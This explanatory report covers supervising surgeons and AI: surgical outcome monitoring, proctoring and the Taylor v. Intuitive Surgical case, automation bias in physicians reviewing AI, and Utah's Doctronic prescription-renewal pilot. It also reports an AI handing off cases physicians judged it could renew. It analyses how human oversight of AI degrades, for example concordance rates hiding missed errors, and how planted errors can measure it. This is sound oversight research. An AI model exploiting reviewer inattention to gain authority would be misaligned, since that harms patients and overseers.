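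Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, applied this kind of test to three sets of past records. For babies who had heart surgery in Bristol between 1984 and 1995, the test could have raised an alarm once the national Cardiac Surgical Register for 1991 was published. For Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered many of his patients, it could have raised one in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data and the comparison group. The results of a team of London heart surgeons did not differ significantly from what was expected. The twelve-year gap for Shipman shows that even a good test can be badly late if it uses the wrong comparison.

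Hospitals should also not treat an alarm as proof of poor performance. Suppose 10 of a hospital group's 100 surgeons have the unacceptable 10% complication rate and the other 90 have the acceptable rate. The test would reject about nine or ten of the poor performers, but also four or five of the acceptable ones, so about a third of the rejected surgeons would have an acceptable rate. *Facing up to surgical deaths*, a commentary on monitoring, says that any suspicion of poor performance should raise an alarm, but that disciplining someone requires near certainty. A hospital that treats each alarm as an accusation will probably set its limits too high to catch anyone early.

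Monitoring deaths also gets harder as results improve. In *Performance monitoring of the arterial switch operation*, Jensen, Ntsinjana and colleagues (2015) went back to the records of de Leval's hospital and found that the share of children who died within 30 days fell from 23% in 1983–92 to 1% in 2003–12. In that last decade, three children died within 30 days and six died between 30 and 90 days, partly because machines could by then keep very sick children alive for longer. A chart of 30-day deaths would have missed those six. Jensen and colleagues suggest tracking 90-day deaths, and found that very long periods on the heart-lung machine and the need for life support afterwards were useful near-miss measures. Other harms, such as the recurrences after rectal cancer surgery, take much longer to appear.

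### Judging the operation itself

If results take years to accumulate, a hospital can look at how the surgeon operates. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, asked 20 surgeons in Michigan for one video each of a laparoscopic gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons, who were not told who was operating, rated the technical skill in each video from 1 to 5. The researchers compared these ratings with the surgeons' results in a registry of 10,343 patients.

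The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Surgeons in the bottom quarter had a complication rate of 14.5%, compared with 5.2% in the top quarter. The bottom quarter's patients were also more likely to die (0.26% against 0.05%) and to need a repeat operation (3.4% against 1.6%). These rates are adjusted for differences in the patients' risk.

This is a striking result for a single video that the surgeons chose themselves. The sequential test above would need about 45 to 60 operations on average to tell a surgeon with a 14.5% complication rate from one with a 5.2% rate. However, each quarter contained only five surgeons, and the study shows that the two groups differed, not that a hospital can judge one surgeon from one video. Better-rated surgeons may also have had other advantages, such as more experienced teams.

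Later studies found a weaker link between skill ratings and outcomes. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) repeated the exercise with 25 surgeons and an easier weight-loss operation. Ratings were not related to overall complications, though the better-rated surgeons had fewer cases of bleeding and fewer repeat operations (0.24% against 0.92%). Skill may matter less when an operation is simple enough for nearly all surgeons to do safely. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* found that patients of high-rated and low-rated bypass surgeons had lost about the same amount of weight after a year.

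A good rating for one operation doesn't predict fewer complications in another either. In *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery*, surgeons with top ratings for gastric bypass had a complication rate of 5.7% for sleeve gastrectomy, and those with bottom ratings had 5.5%, although the two operations use similar instruments in the same part of the body. This supports granting and reviewing privileges one procedure at a time.

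Reviewers are also poor at predicting whether a particular patient will have complications. *Bariatric Surgeons Are Unable to Predict Complications Based on Surgical Video* (DuCoin, 2025) describes a study in which specialists watched videos of 25 sleeve gastrectomies, 13 of which had led to complications. They correctly judged whether there had been a complication 47.3% of the time, slightly less than the 52% they would have scored by answering "yes" every time.

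This is compatible with Birkmeyer and colleagues' findings. Even among surgeons in the bottom quarter for skill, more than 85% of patients had no complications, so a perfect measure of skill would still predict the outcome of any one case poorly. Video is more useful for deciding which surgeons need coaching or a closer review of their results than for explaining why a patient bled. It also gives the hospital evidence within weeks.

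### Bristol

Surgeons at the Bristol Royal Infirmary kept operating on children's hearts for years while unusually many of their patients died. Spiegelhalter compared the unit with 11 other English centres for the public inquiry. Between 1991 and March 1995, children died after 14% of open-heart operations at Bristol, compared with 7% elsewhere after adjustment for age. Bristol had 62 deaths, which he estimated was about 34 more than a typical centre would have had.

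The data were far from perfect. For the group of operations that consisted mainly of arterial switches, hospital records put Bristol's death rate at 58% for 1991–95, but the surgeons' national register put it at 19% for 1988–95. Spiegelhalter could adjust only for age, type of operation and period. Still, both sources showed substantial excess mortality in open-heart surgery overall, and he thought ordinary differences between patients were unlikely to explain such a large gap. He did not assign a cause. His figures compare hospitals, so they can't show how much of the excess was due to any one surgeon.

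According to the Bristol Royal Infirmary Inquiry's *Statistics Relating to the Clinical Performance of Paediatric Cardiac Surgical Services*, the Bristol surgeons James Wisheart and Janardan Dhasmana each kept a log of their operations and used it to audit their own work. Dhasmana said his log helped him recognise problems early. Wisheart also collected his colleagues' figures and produced an annual summary for the service.

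The step that failed was the equivalent of ongoing evaluation. The hospital had results and a national register to compare them with, but the system left much of the checking to the surgeons themselves. The annual summaries generally combined the surgeons' results, so a reader could not easily see whether one was doing worse than another. Most types of operation also had very few patients in any one year, so Wisheart added the previous four or five years' results. This made the figures steadier but could make a recent decline harder to see. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist at the hospital, went back to individual patients' records for his own audit.

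## Can the supervisor be relied on?

At Bristol, the surgeons did much of the checking of their own results. Proctoring brings in somebody else, but that person may be the surgeon's friend or competitor, or an expert paid by the robot's manufacturer. A supervisor can also stop paying attention, which is a bigger worry with an AI system that is nearly always right.

### What a proctor may do

According to the American Academy of Family Physicians' policy *Clinical Proctoring* (2019), a proctor represents the hospital and answers to it. She observes, charges the patient nothing and provides no care. Afterwards she sends a confidential report to the body that decides on privileges. The patient must consent to her being there.

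The law may not protect a proctor who steps in when a patient is in danger. *Training, credentialing, proctoring and medicolegal risks of robotic urological surgery* (2009), the recommendations of the Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons, says that a proctor who only observes should be immune from malpractice claims, but that the legal position of one who intervenes is not clearly defined. *Best Practices for Clinical Proctoring of New Technologies and Techniques* (2022), from SCAI, a society of heart specialists, still listed unclear legal cover for the proctor among the risks. The AAFP says the hospital should indemnify a proctor who has to intervene unexpectedly, which means covering her losses if the patient sues. Without that promise, she is legally safer if she doesn't intervene, even when the patient needs her help.

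Policies also differ on whether the proctor may help with an operation that is going well. The AAFP says she provides no services to the patient, but Huntington Hospital lets her and the surgeon decide whether she assists. Her help may make the operation safer, but she then learns less about what the surgeon can do alone, and her report partly covers her own work.

Proctors disagree about when to take over. *Scaling robotic surgery* (Harji, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) reports a focus group of ten surgeons who proctor robotic bowel surgery in Britain and Ireland. Three only gave advice, five gave advice but took the controls if there was a problem, and two routinely shared the operating. Yet the group's discussion suggested that when a surgeon can't complete a difficult step with the robot, the proctor should encourage the surgeon to go back to a familiar laparoscopic or open technique rather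 than step in. One proctor said that "your job is not to perform the operation" and described this as self-preservation.

Returning to a familiar technique is often the right advice, but the surgeon can refuse it. The group had no official body to ask about who was responsible for the patient. Harji and colleagues recommend that the hospital and the proctor agree in advance on when the proctor may intervene, and that the patient be told. None of the ten proctors reported discussing their role with patients as part of consent.

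### Friends, rivals and manufacturers

At Huntington, a surgeon picks her own proctors from a list and invites them to her cases. Members of her practice may normally do no more than half of the proctoring. The limit is useful, but she can still choose friends from outside the practice. California law keeps proctors' reports out of civil lawsuits. This should make it easier for a proctor to be frank, but it also makes it harder for an injured patient to learn what the proctor thought.

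Robert Wachter, a hospital medicine specialist at the University of California, San Francisco, argues in *New technology poses credentialing challenge* (2015) that proctoring has limited value because collegiality makes it hard for one surgeon to call another unqualified. A competitor has the opposite incentive, since failing a newcomer could keep patients coming to her own practice. The AAFP wants proctors to be impartial, but also wants departments to proctor their own members where possible. These aims can conflict in a small department, where everyone who knows the operation may be the surgeon's partner or competitor.

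An outsider avoids some of this, but for a new robot the outsider often comes from the manufacturer. In Harji and colleagues' study, the companies choose and pay the proctors. They consider how many robotic cases a surgeon has done and whether she already has a relationship with the company, and they relax these criteria when they don't have enough proctors. Seven of the ten proctors in the study had no formal qualification in education, and nobody formally reviews how well proctors do the job. The proctors valued their links with the companies but sometimes felt pressure to show off instruments they wouldn't normally use. One recalled being expected to open five or six.

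The companies also expected proctors to sign surgeons off after one to five cases. The proctors found this difficult, partly because each case could be a different operation. They sometimes thought the hospital or the company had selected an unsuitable surgeon. A proctor who says so may lose the company a customer. The study doesn't show that anyone passed an unsafe surgeon for this reason, and nine of the ten proctors worked with the same company, Intuitive Surgical. But the AAFP's rule that the hospital should pay for an outside proctor is a cheap way to remove the temptation.

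Changing how proctors are paid won't increase their number. When a technique is new, very few people have enough experience to judge it, and Huntington allows exceptions to its usual proctor requirements then. Remote proctoring, in which the expert watches by video, could make better use of those few. Four of the ten proctors had tried it. The group thought it suitable for surgeons who already had some experience with the robot, but not for a surgeon's first cases.

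*Remote proctoring for high-risk coronary interventions with mechanical circulatory support* describes a series of heart procedures during the Covid-19 pandemic and suggests that remote supervision can work. However, the operator and the proctor were both experienced, had worked together for years and had discussed the cases face to face. A hospital with no local expert would usually ask a stranger to watch a beginner, which is much harder through a screen.

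### Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical

In 2008 Fred Taylor, of Bremerton, Washington, had prostate cancer and wanted his prostate removed. His urologist, Scott Bildsten, had removed 80 to 100 prostates by open surgery but was only starting to use Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot. *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc* (Melnick, 2015), the state appeals court's ruling, reports that Bildsten had watched more than ten robotic operations and performed two with a proctor. Those two were "fairly long", but he thought he had done well. He performed his first robotic operation without a proctor on Taylor, on September 9 at Harrison Medical Center.

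Harrison granted the privilege after two proctored cases, the number Intuitive's training required unless the hospital's own protocol specified another. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc*, the state supreme court's later ruling, Owens (2017) notes that Tacoma General Hospital required three and Swedish Medical Center four. Under either rule, a proctor would have been present for Taylor's operation. Intuitive estimated that a surgeon needed 20 to 30 cases to become comfortable with the robot, and experts at the trial said 150 to 250. In *da Vinci Intuitive wins wrongful death trial*, on the law-firm blog Legal Examiner, the Taylors' lawyer attributes the figure of two to a company executive with no medical background.

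Intuitive did tell new users to choose simple cases for their first four to six solo operations. For prostate surgery, this meant patients with a body mass index below 30 and no previous lower abdominal surgery, whom the surgeon could tilt steeply head-down. Taylor had a body mass index of 39 and had undergone three abdominal operations. Bildsten couldn't tilt him far enough, so his intestines kept blocking the camera. After several hours, Bildsten switched from the robot to open surgery.

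Taylor's rectum tore, which led to a serious infection. Melnick writes that Bildsten tore it with his finger after the switch, while Owens writes that Bildsten found the tear before the switch. According to Melnick, the robot didn't cause the tear, but the long attempt to use it still did harm. Taylor spent about 15 hours in the operating room. His muscles broke down, his kidneys failed, his brain swelled, and he had a stroke in intensive care. He was left incontinent and needed a colostomy bag. He died in 2012, and the two sides disputed whether the operation had hastened his death.

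A good proctor would probably have objected before the first incision. *Salesmen in the surgical suite*, a 2013 *New York Times* article by Rabin, reports that Bildsten admitted in court to knowing Taylor "was not an optimal candidate", though he had said in an earlier deposition that nobody warned him about operating on such a heavy patient.

Taylor sued Bildsten, Bildsten's partner, their practice, the hospital and Intuitive. After Taylor died, his widow Josette continued the case. All the defendants except Intuitive settled before trial, and Associated Press' *Justices* reports that the doctor and the hospital paid undisclosed amounts. The plaintiffs wanted $8.45 million from Intuitive, according to Design World's *Court says da Vinci manufacturer is obligated to warn hospitals about risks*.

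Their lawyers also gave the *New York Times* internal company e-mails. In 2009 a sales representative told a hospital in Billings that requiring five supervised operations was "on the high side", and the hospital replied that it would probably lower the number to three. In 2011 a regional sales manager urged staff not to let proctoring or credentialing get in their way. The company told Rabin that it made no recommendations about who was qualified to use the robot. Both e-mails were written after Taylor's operation, so they don't show what happened at Harrison, but the Billings exchange shows that a sales representative can influence how many supervised operations a hospital requires.

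In 2013, ten of the twelve jurors found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning and training Bildsten. One of Intuitive's expert witnesses had told them that Bildsten was negligent. But the judge had refused to instruct the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital, and the appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one. It reasoned that warning the surgeon was enough because he was a "learned intermediary", an expert who receives the manufacturer's warnings and uses them to advise the patient.

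In February 2017 the supreme court disagreed by six votes to three, threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. The hospital had bought the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, so it needed the warnings to design a safe credentialing process. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do. The court also ruled that strict liability applied, so the new jury would judge whether the warnings were adequate, not whether Intuitive had been careful.

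The dissent accepted that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital, but argued that Taylor's widow couldn't sue over a duty owed to somebody else. In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, the appellate lawyer Miller (2017) called the decision an "unwarranted expansion" of the law.

The court made clear that a hospital has its own duty to its patients and that a manufacturer can't leave the hospital uninformed, but it never said that two proctored cases were too few. Intuitive (2023) correctly maintains that its training doesn't grant credentials or privileges, which are up to hospitals and medical boards. But that is little protection if the hospital adopts the manufacturer's minimum as its own.

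### Physicians who check an AI

A physician who reviews an AI system may agree with it too easily, even though she isn't protecting a friend. *AI Consilium* and other recent work draw on several trials of this problem, and one of the clearest took place in Pakistan in 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 physicians each diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

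The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That is an average over six cases, only three of which had flawed advice. If the errors didn't affect scores on the other three, the loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the loss, but it didn't prevent it.

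Experience also helps supervisors resist wrong suggestions, but only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a small randomised simulation in breast imaging, also found that more senior trainees were less easily swayed.

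Reviewers defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Having the AI explain itself doesn't reliably help. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Two newer trials are more encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* is a randomised trial in which general cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of an AI's responses. The cardiologists overseeing the AI usually caught these statements, and together they made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% is the cardiologists' own count, so it may leave out false statements they missed.

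*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%. In 12 of those, pathologists lost a correct diagnosis by adopting the AI's error. They didn't necessarily catch the other 108, since they may have got some of them wrong without the AI too. This is still a much better result than the radiologists', and the AI's error rate was more realistic.

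### Why rare errors are hard to catch

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential account by Parasuraman and Manzey, based on studies in aviation, medicine and the military, that explains this kind of over-reliance as a problem of attention. People have a limited amount of attention and direct it where it seems most useful. If an AI agent is wrong once in 200 prescriptions, a physician who checks each one carefully will find no error in 199 of them. She has other work to do, and the checking comes to feel like a waste of time. A heavier workload makes it more tempting to skim.

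Most of the experiments can't directly test whether a supervisor would keep checking the AI's answers after 500 correct ones, because the researchers made the AI wrong in 30% to 50% of the relevant cases. They do show how persuasive a wrong answer can be to someone who is looking at it. The pathology trial comes closer, but its readers were taking part in an experiment, and a physician at the end of a long clinic may be less careful.

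Inattention also distorts the record that would allow an agent more authority. Suppose the reviewer never objects to a correct decision. The concordance rate is then 1 − *ec*, where *e* is the agent's error rate and *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches. Very different combinations give the same rate:

| Agent's error rate | Errors the reviewer catches | Concordance rate | Errors that get through per 1,000 decisions |
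|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 99.05% | 0.5 |
| 5% | 19% | 99.05% | 40.5 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 99.05% | 90.5 |

The concordance rate can rise as supervision gets worse. If an agent makes errors in 5% of decisions and its reviewer goes from catching 80% of them to catching 20%, concordance climbs from 96% to 99%. A scheme that relaxes supervision at 98% would then do so because the reviewer was missing more errors, even though the agent had not improved.

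### Checking the reviewers

The most direct way to measure *c* is to plant errors. Someone adds wrong decisions to the reviewer's queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients, and counts how many she catches. Suppose she rejects five real decisions out of 1,000 and catches 10 of 20 planted errors. She catches about half, so the agent probably made about ten real errors. With only 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, which would put the real errors at about 7 to 18. To show with 95% confidence that she catches at least 95% of errors, she would have to catch 59 planted errors without a miss.

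The planted errors in the Pakistan and mammogram experiments revealed weaknesses that an ordinary record of agreement would have hidden. If the attention account is right, planted errors should also keep reviewers more alert, because reviewers find errors more often when they check. But the planted errors have to resemble the agent's real mistakes, because a reviewer who catches every tenfold overdose may still miss a plausible dose of the wrong drug.

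Another remedy is to make reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. However, physicians switched to a wrong answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. Fifteen of those switches came in the 23 cases where the physician thought a source supported the AI, and only two came in the other 25.

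Deciding first therefore doesn't stop people from being talked out of a correct answer. It does preserve what they thought before the AI could influence them, and a concordance rate based on those first answers would be much more informative, though it would still need interpreting. In 171 cases in the same study, the AI was right and the physician was wrong, and these were most of the cases where only one of them was right. Somebody else has to settle who was right, and having a physician work through every case from scratch uses up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. A sample of cases may be enough to estimate the rate.

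A second reviewer can help if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If each independently catches 80% of errors, together they catch 96%. But both may find the same wrong answer convincing. In Chanda and colleagues' study, three physicians rated the AI's sources on 192 of the questions, and the published percentages imply that the AI got 24 of these wrong. In 11 of the 24, at least two physicians thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer. They were rating sources rather than judging answers, but the result is still a reason not to assume that two reviewers miss errors independently. A second reviewer is more useful if she sees neither the AI's explanation nor the first reviewer's verdict.

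Finally, the developer shouldn't pay the reviewers. The evidence is indirect. Manufacturers' proctors describe conflicting loyalties, and Intuitive's sales staff pressed a hospital to require fewer supervised cases. A developer whose agent gains authority as concordance rises has a similar reason to prefer reviewers who agree with the agent. Independence wouldn't make a tired reviewer more attentive, so it can't replace planted errors. Utah relied on the developer's own physicians. In such cases, an outsider could at least plant the errors and score the results.

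## How did Utah test an AI that renews prescriptions?

Utah has let an AI renew prescriptions under physicians' supervision, with a plan to reduce the supervision in stages. In the latest published account of the trial, a physician was still approving every renewal, so the results so far show how often physicians agree with the AI, but not how well it prescribes without them.

The AI belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with physicians. Utah is testing the AI in a "regulatory sandbox", a programme that lets the state's AI office suspend a rule for one company for a limited time and study the results. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the final contract despite its title. Doctronic, the AI office and the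 state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the 12-month contract on October 23 and 24, 2025, and Utah announced it on January 6, 2026.

### What the state waived

Prescribing without a licence normally breaks Utah law. Under the contract, the licensing division takes no action over the AI's renewals as long as Doctronic follows the agreed procedures. The division also won't discipline a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals she left to the AI, provided she had no direct contact with the patient. The AI is exempt from a telehealth rule that requires providers to keep medical records and make them available to patients, but Doctronic must log every decision the AI makes.

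The waiver binds only the licensing division, so injured patients can still sue and federal law still applies. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the AI office says that a licensed physician's name is on every prescription and that the licensing standards for the professionals responsible are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the contract, in which the state promises not to discipline the named physician for failing to look at a case. Under that promise, her name does little to protect patients whose cases she never looked at.

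### What the AI may renew, and what it checks

The contract lists 192 drugs and combinations. Many carry little risk, such as vitamin E and the allergy drug loratadine. The list also includes common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. For a few of the listed drugs, such as the blood thinner apixaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide, a mistake can be serious. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician wrote the original. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

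Each request goes through five steps:

1. An outside identity service confirms who the patient is.
2. The patient sends a photo of the pill bottle or an old label, and the AI matches the name and reads the drug and dose.
3. The AI searches Surescripts, a network with records of the prescriptions that pharmacies have filled, in case the patient has a newer prescription.
4. The AI asks about the patient's condition, symptoms, side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health problems, whether the drug is working, and whether the patient has had any necessary lab tests.
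5. The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or hands the case to a physician.

The AI must hand over a case if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, if the case falls outside the guidelines or is too complex, or if the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Doctronic must tell pharmacists that a renewal came from an AI, and pharmacists can refer the renewal to one of the company's physicians.

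These checks are in some ways more thorough than usual, since a busy clinic may approve a renewal without asking the patient anything. But they rely heavily on what patients know about themselves. Someone whose blood pressure has risen may feel fine, and the AI can't measure it. The patient's doctor might notice, but may not know about the renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company sends its data to Surescripts but leaves it to patients to tell their doctors.

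### Three phases and no pass mark

The contract divides the trial into three phases:

- **Phase 1** covers the first 250 patients. A physician must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- **Phase 2** covers the next 1,000 patients. The AI sends renewals to the pharmacy itself, and physicians review all of them afterwards.
- **Phase 3** covers everyone after that. Physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month and analyse escalated cases every quarter. An annual review covers the system's performance and patients' outcomes.

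In phase 1, Doctronic must report to the state the share of requests the AI approves, the concordance rate, and the share of renewals that reach the pharmacy without a technical failure. Phase 2 adds how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician, and phase 3 adds patient satisfaction and speed.

The contract calls these measures "benchmarks" but doesn't set a value for any of them, so an AI with 80% concordance would meet its terms as well as one with 99%. It also doesn't require the state's approval before the company moves from one phase to the next, although the AI office can end the agreement at any time. The office has since said in its FAQ that moving from phase 1 to phase 2 requires its approval. This is better than automatic promotion, but outsiders can't tell what would count as failing because there is no published pass mark.

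Published accounts also disagree about how many renewals physicians must check first. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 renewals in each drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. The signed contract requires far less review before the AI can act alone, because its threshold is 250 patients across all drugs combined. After that, it requires more review than Dinsmore describes, with physicians checking every renewal for the next 1,000 patients.

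The state later adopted a rule close to the one Dinsmore describes. According to the AI office's FAQ, each group of medications now advances separately once Doctronic has filled 250 prescriptions in that group. If the groups are the nine classes on the contract's drug list, phase 1 now requires at least 2,250 prescriptions.

This is a big improvement. With 250 patients and 192 drugs, physicians would have reviewed just over one renewal per drug if each patient had renewed one drug and the requests had been evenly spread. In practice, most requests would have been for a few common drugs, and the AI could have gained authority over flecainide without a physician reviewing any flecainide renewals. Grouping reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The cardiovascular class originally contained about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions average only about six per drug. A good record with statins,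 which lower cholesterol, is weak evidence of how well the AI handles a diuretic that can upset the body's salt balance.

### Results from phase 1

About three months after the tool went live, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted an update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had filed two monthly reports by then, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had also used a published scale to rate the risk of the cases in which its physicians and the AI disagreed. The ratings ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate".

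Outside security testers tried to make the system misbehave and found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely and that firm limits prevented the AI from dispensing controlled substances. That may be true, but hostile users are normal for a prescribing system, because some people will want drugs they shouldn't have.

In May the state published more detailed results from the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* report the main percentages. The table shows them as numbers per 1,000 requests.

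| What the AI did | What the first physician thought | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | More information was needed, such as a lab result | 65 |
| Handed the case to a physician | Handing it over was appropriate | 193 |
| Handed the case to a physician | The AI was too cautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with the AI in about 85% of all cases and in 91% of those where the AI recommended renewal. The second figure matters more for safety, because a renewal that should have waited for a blood test can do harm, while an overcautious AI takes up some of the patient's time. A physician who asked for more information didn't necessarily think the renewal was dangerous.

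Before the trial, Doctronic had advertised a higher number, saying that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Commerce had cited the same figure. It comes from a study of 500 urgent-care visits, whose authors included both of Doctronic's founders. Urgent care mostly involves new complaints, whereas renewing a prescription requires deciding whether a long-term drug is still suitable. Similarly, a hospital would want to see a surgeon's robotic cases before granting her a robotic privilege, even if she had an excellent record in open surgery.

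The results also show that at least one physician considered 97% of the renewals appropriate. This figure is less informative than it looks, because a second physician reviewed a case only when the first wanted more information. The second review could therefore raise the figure but never lower it. A second physician might also have had concerns about some of the renewals that the first approved.

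The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical board, that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. This is the right comparison, but it requires two physicians to judge the same random sample independently. In the published results, the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned, and the two physicians disagreed on most of them.

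These physicians worked for Doctronic, and nobody appears to have planted errors to test their attention. They also judged renewals by the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis of kidney disease, the AI and the physician would both miss it, and the state would record an agreement. The office has started an independent evaluation, which could check the company's figures, but the evaluators would need the patients' other medical records to find errors of this kind.

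Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. Even with 250 recommended renewals, an observed agreement rate of 91% would be compatible with a true rate from about 87% to 94%.

Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. ACDIS reports that the AI office is in no hurry for that change. Caution is sensible, because the AI would then renew borderline requests that physicians now handle. The 91% was measured without those requests, so the company would need new evidence.

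The pilot was still in phase 1 seven months after the partnership began, according to Fierce Healthcare. The contract's original term ran until October 2026. Any continuation requires a decision by the AI office, according to the office's FAQ, but the FAQ doesn't announce a decision or a move to phase 2.

### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the state to suspend the programme immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The signers argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to check for side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works. They said patients who keep renewing without these checks can stay on outdated treatment for years. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription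 program* (2026) reports that several members had also objected at a March meeting that the company was renewing prescriptions without seeing the patient.

The state refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It pointed out that a physician approved every renewal in phase 1, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the AI office could change or cancel the pilot if the pilot missed its safety benchmarks. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory, and complained that the board had sidestepped the intent of the state's open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting.

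The state had the better argument about immediate danger. While a physician approves each renewal, patients face about as much risk as they would with a telehealth doctor who has the same information. But this argument applies only to phase 1, and the purpose of the trial is to move beyond that phase.

The board had a good case that it should have been consulted. The contract already promised to share performance results with the medical board, so someone had expected the board to play a part. Its members also knew things that the earlier reviewers had missed or underrated. Those reviewers had removed several risky drugs from the list before launch but kept flecainide. After members of the medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns about particular drugs, the AI office recommended removing flecainide. The list no longer includes it or butalbital, a barbiturate used in headache pills.

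Other critics focused on the later phases. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous", and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Hospitals also review surgeons episodically, so Public Citizen's objection is strongest if the AI has a weak record when continuous review ends. The lack of a pass mark makes that a real concern.

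Relations have since improved. At a June 18 meeting, the Utah Medical Board heard from outside experts, including the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose guidance covers AI as a tool for clinicians, not as an autonomous practitioner. One board member, James Sutton, noted that the state had started by asking how to do this instead of whether it should. The board discussed forming a working group, which now meets regularly with the AI office and reviews new proposals.

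### Does the AI need the patient's full record?

On May 6, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined the critics' most practical demand, that the AI should see a patient's full medical record before it renews anything. The office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that pharmacy records from Surescripts show which drugs a patient collected, but not the latest kidney test, a falling heart rate, a recent pregnancy or a hospital doctor's note to stop a drug.

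The office considered three options:

- Doctronic could be allowed to renew only if it retrieved the patient's record or the patient had a free video visit.
- Doctronic could have to recommend one of these on the first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declined.
- The rules could stay as they were.

It chose the recommendation, arguing mainly that many ordinary renewals also happen without a full record. Pharmacists in most states can extend a prescription temporarily using pharmacy records, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients they have never met, and covering doctors work quickly through queues of requests. A strict rule would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help. According to one estimate cited in the memo, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

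The memo openly acknowledges the weakness of this comparison. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know her, but a chatbot has neither advantage, and old test results matter most in long-term illness. The office still thought a strict rule would add only modest safety, partly because physicians were reviewing every renewal and partly because the drug list excluded drugs that need routine lab monitoring.

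Neither reason is convincing. The physician's review before issue is temporary. The same memo calls for current lab results before the AI renews certain blood thinners, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal of the diuretic chlorthalidone. If those drugs are safe only with lab results, the list did not exclude every drug for which the record matters. Missing lab results were also a typical reason for physicians to question the AI's recommendations in phase 1.

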